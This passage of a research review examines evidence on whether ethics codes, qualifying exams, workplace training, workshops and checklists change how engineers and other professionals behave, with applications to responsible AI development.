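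*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether reading the code affects what people say they would do. The participants were 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Each imagined having just joined a fictional company as lead developer. The researchers told all of them that the company's culture had an ethical backbone. For about half, chosen at random, this was the ACM code, which they read in a short version with a link to the full text. For the control group, it was only "strong ethical standards".

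Everyone then responded to the same 11 vignettes in random order. Seven came from real dilemmas, mostly ones developers had posted on an online forum, and four came from an earlier study of business ethics. For each vignette, participants chose one of two actions or said they were unsure.

One vignette resembles a dispute between two self-driving car companies, Waymo and Uber, in which a Waymo engineer took company code home and later left to work for a competitor. Participants could either copy data to a personal hard drive and keep developing at home, or stay at work longer. Among the professionals, 41 of the 49 who saw the code of ethics (84%) chose to stay at work, as did 47 of the 56 in the control group (84%).

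McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on any of the 11 vignettes, for students or professionals. Some participants might have skipped the code, so the researchers tracked how the students, but not the professionals, used the web page that contained it. The result was the same when they excluded students who had neither opened the code nor spent 30 seconds on the page.

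On the Waymo vignette, most people already chose the safer option, so the code of ethics had little room to improve the answers. It had more room on another vignette, about software that evades a test. That vignette resembles the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars reduced their emissions only during regulators' tests. Of the 105 professionals, 42 said they would build the software. The proportion was 43% among those who had seen the code and 38% in the control group.

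The experiment could still have missed a moderate effect. When opinion on a vignette is evenly split, a gap between groups of 49 and 56 people has to reach about 20 percentage points to be statistically significant, and the correction for testing 11 vignettes can raise that threshold. On a vignette about collecting user data, 59% of the professionals who saw the code chose one of the options, compared with 46% of the control group. The study was too small to tell whether this difference was due to chance.

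Members of the control group had read that their new employer had strong ethical standards, so the experiment measured only what the code added to a general reminder about ethics. Some of them probably knew the code already, since 39 of the 105 professionals knew that ACM had one.

Emailing the code to engineers once is unlikely to change their decisions much, since people who had read it minutes earlier did not answer significantly differently from the control group. But ACM also wants the code to help people identify harms they might have overlooked, and a vignette can't test this well because it already presents the dilemma. The experiment also didn't test years of membership, a credible threat of expulsion, or an engineer's use of the code to win an argument with a manager. McNamara and colleagues cite several studies from other fields in which people who had a code made fewer unethical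 choices in simulated decisions, and others that found no significant effect.

Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when asked whether they recognised any news stories in the vignettes. None of them had agreed to build the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44. This may mean memorable cases influence people more than general principles do. But the researchers had not assigned anyone to learn about the scandal, so the students who remembered it may have been more interested in ethics.

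### Investment advisers and a changed exam

The best evidence that professional requirements can change conduct comes from finance. Many US investment advisers qualify by passing the Series 66 exam. Its rules and ethics questions cover topics such as record-keeping, permitted forms of payment, and the duty to put an investor's interests first. On 1 January 2010, these questions were cut from 80 of the exam's 100 to 50, while technical questions about investments and markets increased from 20 to 50.

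Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter's *Can ethics be taught?* (2020) compared advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year but had passed different versions of the exam. Those who had passed the version with more ethics were one-fourth less likely to commit misconduct. The data covered nearly 1.2 million advisers and other financial representatives between 2007 and 2017, according to an MIT Sloan press release, *Can ethics be taught?* (2019).

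According to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas teaching site, the researchers relied largely not on advisers' own accounts but on BrokerCheck, a public database that includes customer complaints, regulatory actions, dismissals and court proceedings. *Study finds ethics can be taught—in finance, at least* (Sutherland, 2020) reports that about one in 12 representatives and advisers has misconduct on record, ranging from failing to explain a risk to theft. The one-fourth difference applies to the chance of misconduct in a given year. As an invented example, if 4 in every 1,000 advisers who passed the newer exam committed misconduct in a year, about 3 in every 1,000 of the others would.

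There are several possible explanations for the difference.

The older exam may have taught advisers more about rules and ethics, because candidates had reason to spend more time studying them. To check whether advisers had simply learned more rules, the researchers looked separately at 18,754 incidents of theft, fraud and deceit, which people know are wrong without studying for an exam. They found a similar pattern and concluded that the exam had affected advisers' sense of acceptable conduct. The least experienced advisers responded most, which fits the idea that early training prepares people for later temptations.

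The older exam may have screened out more people who knew or cared little about the rules. The pass mark rose from 71% to 75% on the day the content changed (Hill, 2010, *Recent Changes Regarding the Series 65 and Series 66 Examinations*), so the exam became stricter overall, but it could be more lenient on rules. A candidate who got every technical question right needed 51 of the 80 rules questions (64%) to pass the older version, but only 25 of 50 (50%) to pass the newer one. Kowaleski and colleagues conclude that screening does not fully explain their result. How much it explains might not matter to a regulator, because an exam that keeps out dishonest advisers also protects clients, but it matters a good deal to a company that wants to train the engineers it already has.

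Everyone who passed the older exam did so before 2010, and some qualified during the financial crisis, which may have affected their attitudes. Some of the worst offenders from those years may also have left the industry early, making those who remained look unusually honest. The researchers adjusted for experience, which should reduce this problem, but no adjustment can remove every difference between two generations of advisers.

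Comparing advisers within the same firm, place and year largely rules out the explanation that honest firms might have hired more people who had passed the older exam. The exam had less effect at firms where misconduct was common. In *Can ethics be taught?*, an article for MIT Sloan, Walsh reports that it often had no effect on advisers at such firms or on advisers who already had a record of misconduct.

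Advisers who had passed the older exam were also more likely to leave firms in trouble. After news broke in 2016 that the bank Wells Fargo had opened millions of fake accounts, they were the most likely of its advisers to leave, Sutherland writes. More generally, their departures from a firm helped to predict scandals there. Leaving is a real change in conduct, but a firm that loses its more scrupulous employees may become worse. An AI company whose most careful engineers resigned could likewise release more flawed models.

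The exam study is much better evidence about conduct than the ACM experiment, since it used records of what people did over several years. The two results don't contradict each other, because the advisers had studied for an exam they needed to pass to do their job, while the developers had spent a few minutes with a document.

### Applying the result to machine learning engineers

The result would carry over only if machine learning engineers had to take an exam early in their careers, with enough weight on ethics that they had to study it. A voluntary exam would have the same self-selection problem as voluntary courses.

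Engineers would also need clear rules to learn. An adviser who forges a client's signature has plainly done wrong, but engineers often disagree about how large a difference in error rates between groups is acceptable. They could learn how to measure the difference by studying for an exam, but they couldn't learn when to stop a release until a regulator or employer set a limit.

The individual would also have to control the outcome. An adviser can prevent a theft by deciding not to steal, whereas an engineer often needs a manager's agreement to delay a release. The finance result is most relevant to things engineers can do or refuse to do alone, such as inventing a test result or copying personal data without permission.

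In the MIT Sloan press release, Sutherland suggests that ethics training may work partly by making people value their reputation more. Clients and future employers can look up a financial adviser's misconduct in BrokerCheck, but they have no similar way to find out who approved a harmful model, so an engineer's reputation is less at risk.

### Certificates for people and for organisations

The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) has offered a certificate for AI governance professionals since 2024. Candidates take a multiple-choice exam on how AI systems work, which laws and standards apply to them, and how organisations should manage their development and use. Holders must keep up their training to stay certified. The certificate suits lawyers, privacy specialists and risk managers as well as engineers, and AI companies don't generally need certified staff to release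 a model.

Passing the IAPP's exam counts as learning in Kirkpatrick's scheme, not behaviour. The Series 66 is also a written exam, so the format alone doesn't rule out an effect on conduct. But advisers had to pass an exam to qualify, whereas people choose to take the IAPP's, so if certified employees were more careful, self-selection could explain it.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, applies to organisations rather than people. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to direct its AI work. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, make sure staff are competent, check its own procedures and correct problems. An outside auditor can then certify that the management system meets the standard. Amazon Web Services, a large cloud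 provider, and Anthropic, a frontier lab, had both obtained certification by January 2025.

The auditor examines the management system and does not certify that each model is safe or fair. Suppose a bank's new loan model wrongly rejects older applicants more often than younger ones. The auditor can check whether the bank assessed the model's effects, recorded the problem and made someone responsible for it. But the standard doesn't set a maximum difference in error rates, so a manager could follow the procedure, accept the risk and release the model unchanged.

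Certifying an organisation could affect release decisions in a way that certifying an individual engineer cannot. If the company's procedure requires a named manager to review a product's assessment before release, an engineer with a concern knows where to take it, and the manager can't easily claim not to have known. Whether this changes products depends on how often managers then delay or alter a release. A company could check by comparing its release records from before and after certification, ideally with those of a similar uncertified company as well. Counting flaws fixed before release would be more informative than counting completed assessments, which will probably increase whether or not anyone acts on them.

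## Training people who already have the job

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to make sure its staff are competent, and many companies that aren't certified want the same thing. Companies have four main ways to train people who are already building models.

An online module, usually a set of short videos and a quiz, teaches every employee about risks and company rules. A team workshop takes one team away from its work for a day or two to think about its own product, and is meant to change what the team plans to build. Mentoring and peer learning happen through conversations, reading groups and chat channels, and help people with a problem when it comes up. An RAI champion is a practitioner who promotes responsible AI in a team, either out of personal motivation or because the role was assigned. Champions are supposed to remind colleagues about responsible AI and encourage them to raise concerns.

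The costs are very different. The figures below are for an invented company with 200 engineers.

| Option | Assumption | Staff hours a year | What it is meant to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory online module | One hour for everyone | 200 | Awareness of risks and rules |
| Team workshop | One eight-hour day for everyone | 1,600, plus facilitators | What a team sees as its job, and its plans |
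| Mentoring | 50 engineers each meet a colleague for an hour a month | 1,200 | Judgement about a current problem |
| RAI champions | 20 engineers spend four hours a week on it for 45 weeks | 3,600 | Whether people raise concerns |

Champions take the most staff time of the approaches here, but that time may never appear in a budget. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020) interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI, 11 of whom did so as volunteers outside their official jobs. A few described stress connected with the work.

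No study has yet shown that any of the four causes engineers to release better models. The strongest evidence on whether workplace training changes behaviour comes from other subjects, where researchers could record what employees did.

### A trial of phishing training

A phishing email is meant to trick its reader into clicking a link that steals a password or installs harmful software. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health in 2023. In each of eight months, the employer sent everyone a fake phishing email and recorded who clicked.

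The employer had randomly assigned its staff to five groups. In four of them, anyone who clicked saw a training page immediately. The pages were either static text or interactive exercises, and some used the email the person had just fallen for. In the fifth group, people who clicked saw only an error message.

Employees in the four training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often, on average, than those in the fifth. The difference is statistically significant but small, equivalent to 17 fewer clicks on a fake email sent to 1,000 people. The content of the email mattered far more, since 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password and 30.8% on one about vacation policy. The training groups included people who had never clicked and so had never seen the training, so the effect on those who did see it may have been larger.

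More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. People who completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking again than people who were given one and didn't complete it. Completing a static page didn't lower the odds. Ho and colleagues take this as some evidence that the interactive exercises taught people something, because if careful people were simply more likely to finish, the static pages should show the same pattern. This is reasonable but not conclusive. Answering a series of questions takes more patience than scrolling to a button, so the people who finished the interactive exercises may have been more careful to begin with.

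Employees also had to complete a security module every year, with videos and quizzes, much of it about phishing and similar tricks. Those who had finished it in the past month clicked about as often as those who had last finished it more than a year earlier. This comparison was not randomised, and it could not detect a permanent benefit because it included no one who had never taken the module. But if the benefit is permanent, there is little reason to repeat the module every year.

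An annual ethics module for engineers would have much the same format, being compulsory, general and finished months before anyone needs it. The phishing task is simpler in some ways, because there is a right answer and the employee needs nobody's permission to give it. But a phishing email is designed to deceive and people deal with it in seconds, whereas an engineer may have weeks to examine a model. The trial is most relevant to noticing a problem, which is the first step towards changing a release. It gives companies little reason to expect that an annual module will help an engineer notice a flaw months later.

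### An hour of diversity training

The second trial is closer to ethics training in content. Chang, Milkman and colleagues (2019), in *The mixed effects of online diversity training*, ran it at a large global organisation, which invited 10,983 salaried employees to take an online course. Of these, 3,016 began and were randomly assigned to a course on bias and stereotyping or to a similar-looking one on active listening and psychological safety (feeling able to speak up without being punished). The median time to finish was 68 minutes.

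The bias course was well designed by the standards of such courses. Employees took a test of their own unconscious associations, got feedback, learned strategies for overcoming stereotypes and practised those strategies on workplace scenarios. The researchers measured attitudes and intentions at the end of the course, and behaviour over the following months. The employer collected the behavioural data through what looked like ordinary company programmes, so employees had no reason to connect those programmes with the training.

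| Measure | When | Effect of the bias course on all employees |
|---|---|---|
| Support for women, in a survey | End of course | 0.15 standard deviations higher |
| Willingness to admit one's own gender bias | End of course | 0.22 standard deviations higher |
| Intended conduct in workplace scenarios | End of course | 0.15 standard deviations better |
| Women invited to an informal mentoring chat | 3 weeks after enrolment closed | No significant effect |
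| Women nominated for excellent work | 6 weeks after | No significant effect |
| Offers to talk to a new female colleague rather than a male one | 14 weeks after | No significant effect |

Some groups did behave differently. Women in the United States who took the bias course invited about one more woman for every five participants, largely because they approached senior colleagues who could help their own careers. American employees from racial minorities nominated more minority colleagues for excellent work. This is encouraging, but Chang and colleagues examined many subgroups, and the people whose behavior changed were mostly not the ones whose bias the course was meant to reduce. Attitudes shifted most among employees outside the United States, who had been less supportive of women at the start.

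The scenario test is much like the vignettes researchers use to evaluate ethics courses for engineers. Employees gave better answers to it after the course, but on average their treatment of women did not change in the three ways the researchers recorded. A company that relied on the scenarios alone would have counted the course as a success. Part of the improvement may have come from employees giving the answers they thought were expected.

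An hour-long course on fairness in machine learning would resemble the diversity course in length, format and subject, and its audience would also be salaried professionals. The diversity course even had two advantages: everyone who took it had volunteered, and inviting a colleague for coffee is easier than delaying a product. But the three behaviours are a narrow sample of what people do at work, and an engineering course could teach a specific task, such as testing a model separately on different groups of users, which might carry over to the job more easily than a general attitude.

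### An exercise that may have encouraged excuses

Some ethics training asks people to reflect on their own values, on the theory that they will then want to live up to those values. Bruton, Brown and colleagues (2019), in *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices*, tried this on 201 scientists. Questionable research practices, such as changing a study's design to please a funder, fall short of fraud but can mislead.

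About half of the scientists, chosen at random, spent three to five minutes writing about how they practised research integrity and how this fitted their core ethical standards. The others wrote about why fabrication, falsification and plagiarism are wrong. Everyone then rated how willing they were to engage in 15 questionable practices, from 1 to 7. Those who had written about their own integrity were no less willing (an average of 2.83, against 2.63 in the other group). They also agreed slightly more with statements that excused such conduct (*d* = 0.25), though chance could explain this difference (*p* = 0.074).

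People who did the exercise scored worse than the other group on all five of the study's measures, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Bruton and colleagues suggest that the exercise may have led people to rationalise, because someone who has just described herself as an honest researcher may find it easier to believe that anything she does is acceptable. The other group had also written about misconduct, so the study can't show whether the exercise did harm or merely worked less well than the alternative. The study also measured only what scientists said they would do.

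In an exploratory analysis of the group that wrote about fabrication and plagiarism, scientists who mentioned harm to other people, such as patients, rated the questionable practices as less defensible than those who did not (2.66 against 3.11). The scientists chose what to mention, so those who mentioned harm may already have been more concerned about others. Still, engineers might learn more from thinking about the people a model could hurt than from thinking about their own good character.

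### Data scientists who ignored the templates

Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, tested something close to this idea, though they had set out to help a technology organisation improve its responsible AI templates and procedures. During 2023 they interviewed five people there and observed about 22 hours of governance meetings, project meetings and one-to-one working sessions.

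The organisation's governance team had written templates with step-by-step instructions, produced training materials and coached data scientists individually. The data scientists mostly ignored these efforts. One completed only the part of a system design template about data sources, which she needed for her current task, and skipped the sections on fairness and validation. Another said she would use the assessment templates only if someone made her. One team did complete them, but afterwards, to show clients that it had complied. In the project meetings that the governance team attended, responsible AI came up once, in passing.

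One data scientist, when asked directly about possible concerns, immediately said there were none. Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage has taught engineers to associate responsible AI with race and gender, so those whose models involve neither assume the subject is irrelevant and may overlook a privacy or safety problem. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers call it a conjecture, and people with client deadlines had other reasons to skip a form.

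The researchers studied only one organisation and saw meetings rather than daily work, but their observations are a useful check on what companies say about themselves. Judged by its documents alone, this organisation would have looked like a model of good practice. The completed templates would also have been misleading, because one team had filled them in after the decisions they were supposed to inform.

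### Stories of harm from the engineer's own model

Nahar and colleagues concluded that the data scientists needed motivation more than they needed another template. The researchers built a tool that uses a language model to turn a description of an engineer's project into short stories about harm the project could cause. In one example, software that schedules lift repairs keeps delaying maintenance on the accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it. The one employee who depends on the lift is trapped in it for hours.

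The researchers call these "sticky stories" and intend them to be concrete, severe, surprising, varied and relevant to the engineer's work. The tool lists people the project might affect, including less obvious ones, and combines them with different types of harm. It then rewrites the stories to make them less predictable and more specific. For comparison, the researchers had the language model write ordinary stories of similar length from a single prompt.

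The researchers advertised a study of machine learning evaluation in general, to avoid attracting only people who already cared about responsible AI. They screened 291 responses and got usable data from 29 practitioners. Each participant worked through two parts of Microsoft's responsible AI assessment for a project of their own. One part covers whether a system could distribute resources or opportunities unfairly, and the other covers whether it could stereotype, demean or erase people. Everyone did the first task without stories. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned each participant either ordinary or sticky stories.

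| Average per participant | Ordinary-story group | Sticky-story group |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on first task, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on second task, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms named in second task | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

The people who read sticky stories spent twice as long on the second task as the other group and named more than four times as many new categories of harm. Both groups had first done a task without stories, so practice can't explain the difference. Reading time can't explain much of the difference in time either, since two stories came to about 350 words. Participants could ask for more, though, and one read five and spent 31 minutes on the task.

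Some participants changed a lot. One, who worked on code generation, said at first that he didn't really believe in responsible AI. He spent two minutes on the first task and listed no harms. He also found the stories implausible, but then accepted that his system could work worse for code written by people who don't use English. The five participants who already promoted responsible AI seemed to gain little from the stories, which suggests that studies of volunteers could easily miss the value of such a tool.

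Counting harm categories may overstate how well the stories work. The researchers used the same published classification of harms to generate the sticky stories and to score the answers, so a participant who read stories about two kinds of harm could name both without having learned to find a third. A stronger test would be to give the same people another project a month later, with no stories, and check whether they still found more kinds of harm.

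Two months later, the researchers asked 25 of the participants what they had done since. Nine replied, six of whom had read sticky stories. These six described practical changes, such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection or checking data for safety before training a model on it. The three from the other group reported less. People who had changed nothing had less reason to reply, and nobody checked the replies against the projects.

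The study therefore measured how well people identified harms during a session of about an hour, not whether they released different models. As in the earlier worked example, if managers seldom acted on the harms people noticed, noticing more of them would lead to few extra fixed releases. However, stories are easy to produce, and a team could read them while it can still change its design.

### Google's moral imagination workshops

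A workshop gives a team more time to do this kind of thinking together. Between 2019 and 2025, Google ran more than 70 "moral imagination" workshops for about 1,000 people on its product and research teams. *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) describes how the workshops worked and how they went wrong. At one to two days per person, the programme took 1,000 to 2,000 working days, not counting the facilitators' time.

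Days or weeks before each workshop, the facilitators talked with whoever had asked for it. They then wrote a scenario about the future of the team's technology. According to an earlier account, *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination* (2023), the scenario was set five or ten years ahead and ended on a cliffhanger. At the workshop, participants played users, regulators, people affected by the product or people trying to abuse it. They discussed which values were at stake and who was responsible for what. Finally, they wrote "responsibility objectives", such as a design change or an investigation they would carry out, for the team's ordinary planning documents.

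Lange and colleagues list 24 ways in which such a workshop can fail. In one workshop, a senior manager spoke first and presented the ethical questions as justifications for decisions he had already made, while the junior engineers kept quiet. The facilitators switched to collecting written answers before any discussion, and by the afternoon the junior engineers were challenging him. In another, a facilitator made a mistake about how the team's system worked, and several engineers visibly lost interest until a more technically knowledgeable colleague corrected the mistake. Groups of 8 to 16 worked better than groups of more than 20.

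Some participants came to the workshops suspicious because earlier compulsory ethics training had been abstract or impossible to apply, so poor training may make later workshops harder to run. Teams also tended to postpone workshops when a major launch was approaching, which is when they had the most to decide.

When teams wrote a workshop's objectives into their planning documents, the workshop still influenced project discussions later. Workshops that ended in general conversation usually had little lasting effect. Writing objectives into plans is therefore useful advice, though the teams that did so may have been more committed from the start. Plans can also become outdated. One team had to drop its objectives when a reorganisation changed the project, although the presentation and internal website it made after the workshop still attracted interest.

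There is no good evidence on whether the workshops changed Google's products. According to the 2023 account, research to measure their efficacy was under way. Three years later, Lange and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal evaluation of outcomes and no systematic record of whether teams carried out their objectives. They also acknowledge that facilitators were judging their own work and that every team had volunteered. A company that runs similar workshops could do better with little effort by checking each team's objectives six months later and recording which ones led to a change in the code, the data or the launch plan.

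Other companies use workshops too. *Using Case Studies to Teach Responsible AI to Industry Practitioners* describes sessions that researchers developed and ran with Meta, based on interactive case studies.

### Learning from colleagues

Practitioners learn much of what they know about responsible AI outside training programmes. Madaio, Kapania and colleagues (2024), in *Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job*, interviewed 16 AI practitioners and 24 people who had created training for them, across 16 organisations. Most had taught themselves by looking for papers, videos and online courses, following people on social media and asking colleagues.

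Learning this way costs the employer little, but what people find depends on luck. One interviewee said a newcomer might not know to search the company's materials for "responsible AI", since colleagues had previously called the subject fairness or human-centred machine learning. Several worried about whether they could trust what they found. People who learn from a mentor also pick up the mentor's view of what matters, which is a problem if the mentor thinks fairness is somebody else's job.

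The trainers told Madaio and colleagues that they preferred live teaching in small groups, particularly for questions about society rather than code. Their employers wanted something short that could reach thousands of people, so the training was often self-study material or a video a few minutes long. Much of the content was about calculating fairness metrics, using toolkits or following the company's review process, partly because these are easier to teach and mark. One trainer said a colleague had found employees who knew the company had AI principles but couldn't name any of them.

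Practitioners said they wanted to learn how to take a concern to a manager, but trainers found this difficult to teach. A mentor who knows the manager could give more specific advice than any training module.

For *The Conduit by which Change Happens*, Solyst, Wilcox and Madaio (2025) held workshops with 21 people who teach responsible AI in industry. They found that colleagues learn from one another during the main stages of the work. This suggests that a company could pair an inexperienced engineer with an experienced one on a real assessment instead of scheduling separate lessons. Many of the papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed also call for more training on the job. These calls are evidence that researchers and practitioners see a need, but not that the training works.

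The case for champions has the same weakness. None of these studies compares teams that have a champion with teams that don't, although a respected colleague could plausibly notice a flaw or encourage someone to speak up. In the organisation that Nahar and colleagues observed, enthusiastic people on the governance team coached the data scientists, who still did little more than tick boxes. These coaches were outside the project teams, so a champion who shares the team's work and deadlines might do better. A company that wants to find out could give champions to some teams a year before others and compare what the teams change in their products. It should also give the champions paid hours for the job, because otherwise the results could depend on how much unpaid work they can take on.

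### The EU's AI literacy duty

Some companies have to train their staff whether or not they expect it to change anything. Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act applies to companies that provide AI systems and to those that use them in their work. It originally required them to ensure that their staff had adequate AI literacy, broadly an understanding of how AI systems work and what risks they carry.

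A November 2025 proposal would have replaced the AI literacy duty in the EU AI Act with measures to encourage training, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. The final amendment, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened the duty instead. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Companies must still take measures to support AI literacy among their employees and others who act on their behalf, but they no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level, as KI-Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains.

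The law therefore gives companies a reason to offer training but little reason to find out whether it works. A company could probably point to an annual module and a list of the people who completed it.

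## Checklists and explicit requirements during development

A company can tell engineers what it wants while they work, through a written requirement for a task or a checklist the team goes through before moving on, instead of relying on them to remember their training.

### Knowing how and being asked

A company that keeps its users' passwords in readable form exposes all of them to anyone who steals the database. Developers can prevent this by hashing each password, which turns it into a value that is very hard to convert back. They also add a salt, a random value that differs for each user, so that two people with the same password have different hashes.

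In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues observed 20 computer science students working on password storage. They told some students to store the passwords securely and gave the others the task without mentioning security. Students might take less care with an exercise than with a real product, so the researchers later gave a similar task to freelance developers who believed they were coding for a company. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021), a later study that summarises these experiments, reports that neither students nor freelancers considered security unless prompted, and that the freelancers seldom stored passwords securely without a prompt.

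A reminder to store passwords securely teaches no cryptography, so if it changes the code, the developers already knew enough to do better and had left security out because nobody mentioned it. Another course on hashing would do little for them. In the earlier worked example, adding a clear one-sentence request to the task description would raise the share of flaws that engineers notice, at least for the flaw it names.

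However, asking developers to store passwords securely is not always enough, because someone with a mistaken idea of "securely" can follow the instruction and still get it wrong. Both students and freelancers had misconceptions about secure storage, and the freelancers had a wider range of them. The developers in *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* who stored passwords insecurely thought they were following best practice. A better requirement would name the approved function for hashing and salting, and would also require a reviewer to confirm that the code calls it. Naming the function matters because cryptographic frameworks tend to offer secure storage as an option that developers have to switch on.

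Experts largely agree on how to store passwords but agree much less on what makes a model fair, so a requirement about fairness takes more work to write than one about password storage.

### Writing an item that a team can fail

"Consider affected groups" is a typical fairness item. A team can tick it after thirty seconds' thought, and nobody could show that the team was wrong to do so. Suppose the team is building a voice assistant that takes orders for a restaurant chain. With invented names and numbers, the item could become:

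> Before the first restaurant gets a new version, Priya Shah, who runs evaluation, reports the share of spoken orders that the model gets wrong for each of the five accent groups in the test set, using one order from each of at least 1,000 speakers per group. If any group has fewer than 1,000 speakers or an error rate more than 3 percentage points above the overall rate, the team holds the version back until they fix the problem or the product director signs a dated exception.

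The new checklist item goes at a point where work already pauses. Surgical teams go through their checklist before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. A software team might pause at the design review, before training a model on new data and before the product reaches its first customers. An item about data belongs at the earlier pauses, because changing the data a day before launch is expensive.

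The item also names one person who has to answer. If "the team" is responsible, each member can assume that someone else ran the test. Aviation researchers similarly recommend that the co-pilot read out each item and the pilot confirm it. The item also states what happens if the answer is no, so Priya doesn't have to start an argument about whether a bad result matters.

The minimum is 1,000 speakers because small samples produce false alarms, and a team that often sees false alarms will soon start signing exceptions without reading them. Suppose the model gets 10% of orders wrong overall and does no worse for one particular accent. With 200 speakers, that group would still show an error rate above 13% about 7% of the time by chance. With 1,000 speakers, this would happen about once in a thousand tests.

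A list of such items has to be short. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, and the guidance on how to use it is in a separate packet. Airline pilots have missed critical actions because they skipped or bundled items they thought other checks already covered.

The rewritten item also has limits. Someone has to choose the 3 points, and a different number might be just as defensible. The test also can't detect a problem in a group missing from the test set, such as people who stammer. To avoid such gaps, a team needs an open discussion early in the design, when it decides which groups to test. "Consider affected groups" is a reasonable topic for that discussion, though it works poorly as a check before a release.

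### Surgical checklists

Researchers have tested checklists more thoroughly in surgery than in software, and there they can count deaths and complications instead of relying on what surgeons say. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, introduced the WHO checklist at eight hospitals in eight cities, including Seattle, New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania. The death rate fell by almost half. Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist, and in July 2010 Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared three-month periods before and after adoption at 101 hospitals.

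| | Eight hospitals, before | Eight hospitals, after | Ontario, before | Ontario, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients or operations | 3,733 | 3,955 | 109,341 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% | 7.0% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Deaths in Ontario fell by 6 per 10,000 operations, a change that was not statistically significant. The odds of death after adoption were 0.91 times the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03). The data are therefore compatible with anything from a fall of about a fifth to no benefit, but not with the near-halving in the first study.

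The many minor operations in Ontario's figures don't seem to fully explain the difference. A checklist can't prevent many deaths among patients at low risk, and 61% of the Ontario patients went home the same day. But even among those who stayed in hospital, whose risk was close to that in the eight-hospital study, deaths fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%, which could be due to chance.

Staff in Ontario may not have used the checklist properly. The hospitals reported using it in 92% of operations in the first three months of public reporting and in at least 98% after that. *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, in The Hospitalist, reports that Dr Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health was sceptical of such figures in an editorial published with the study. Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist for only 39% of operations after it became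 mandatory. The odds of death fell by about three-quarters among patients with a complete checklist and did not fall among those with a partial one. This is weaker evidence for completing the checklist than it looks, because staff are probably more likely to skip items in an emergency, when the patient is already in greater danger.

Training may also have made a difference. Ontario did not require formal team training. Of the 101 hospitals, 97 ran an educational programme or made some other special effort, but they did not follow a common standard. Most of the other studies with large benefits combined the checklist with extensive team training, or used a much longer set of checklists covering the whole hospital stay. Training doesn't guarantee a benefit, though. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American programme with team training,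 monitoring and coaching. Infections after bowel surgery fell by half in that programme, but the overall death rate was 0.9% before and 1.0% after.

The original result may also have overstated the checklist's benefit. Haynes and colleagues had no comparison hospitals, so they could not separate the checklist's effect from that of anything else that improved during the study. Staff who know that researchers are watching may work more carefully, and hospitals whose results improve are more likely to publish them. Urbach and colleagues avoided this selective publication by including nearly every hospital in the province that performed surgery.

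These explanations could all be true, and the two studies can't show how much each contributes. A company that orders every team to complete a checklist and then counts the completed forms is in much the same position as Ontario, and should expect the same result unless it does something more, such as watching how teams use the list.

### Fairness checklists in AI teams

Nobody has done a comparable study of an AI checklist, counting harms before and after its introduction. The research so far is mostly about what practitioners want from such a checklist and what obstacles they face.

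Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. They interviewed some of the practitioners, drafted a checklist, and revised it over two rounds of workshops, where participants marked which items would be easy or difficult for their teams. The draft covered six stages, from the first idea for a system to its maintenance after launch. Each stage had 6 to 14 items, so the draft had at least 36, about twice as many as the surgical checklist.

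Most participants liked the idea of a checklist, largely because without one, fairness work depended on whoever cared enough to bring it up. One participant described having to be an "annoying squeaky wheel" because the process had no point at which anyone was supposed to speak. Others feared for their careers or didn't want a reputation as the person who stops launches. A checklist that requires someone to report problems makes reporting part of that person's job, so it may help people raise concerns as well as notice flaws. Madaio and colleagues point to a similar effect in surgery, where nurses felt more able to raise safety concerns after checklists were introduced.

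Participants disagreed with advice like that above about items that a team can fail. One warned that any item with a numerical target would be easy to game "without making things more fair". A team could, for example, drop the most difficult recordings from the test set. Madaio and colleagues therefore left out thresholds and used words such as "scrutinize", because they wanted to start conversations. They compare this to structural engineering, where a checklist can confirm that the right people have met and discussed the risks.

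The worry about gaming is justified, but leaving out the numbers doesn't prevent it, because a team told to "scrutinize" something can simply say that it has. With a number, a reviewer can at least repeat the test. The published checklist is a partial compromise, since teams set their own fairness criteria and later check the system against them. If the system fails and the team can't fix it, the team has to document why and "consider" stopping, but it can still launch.

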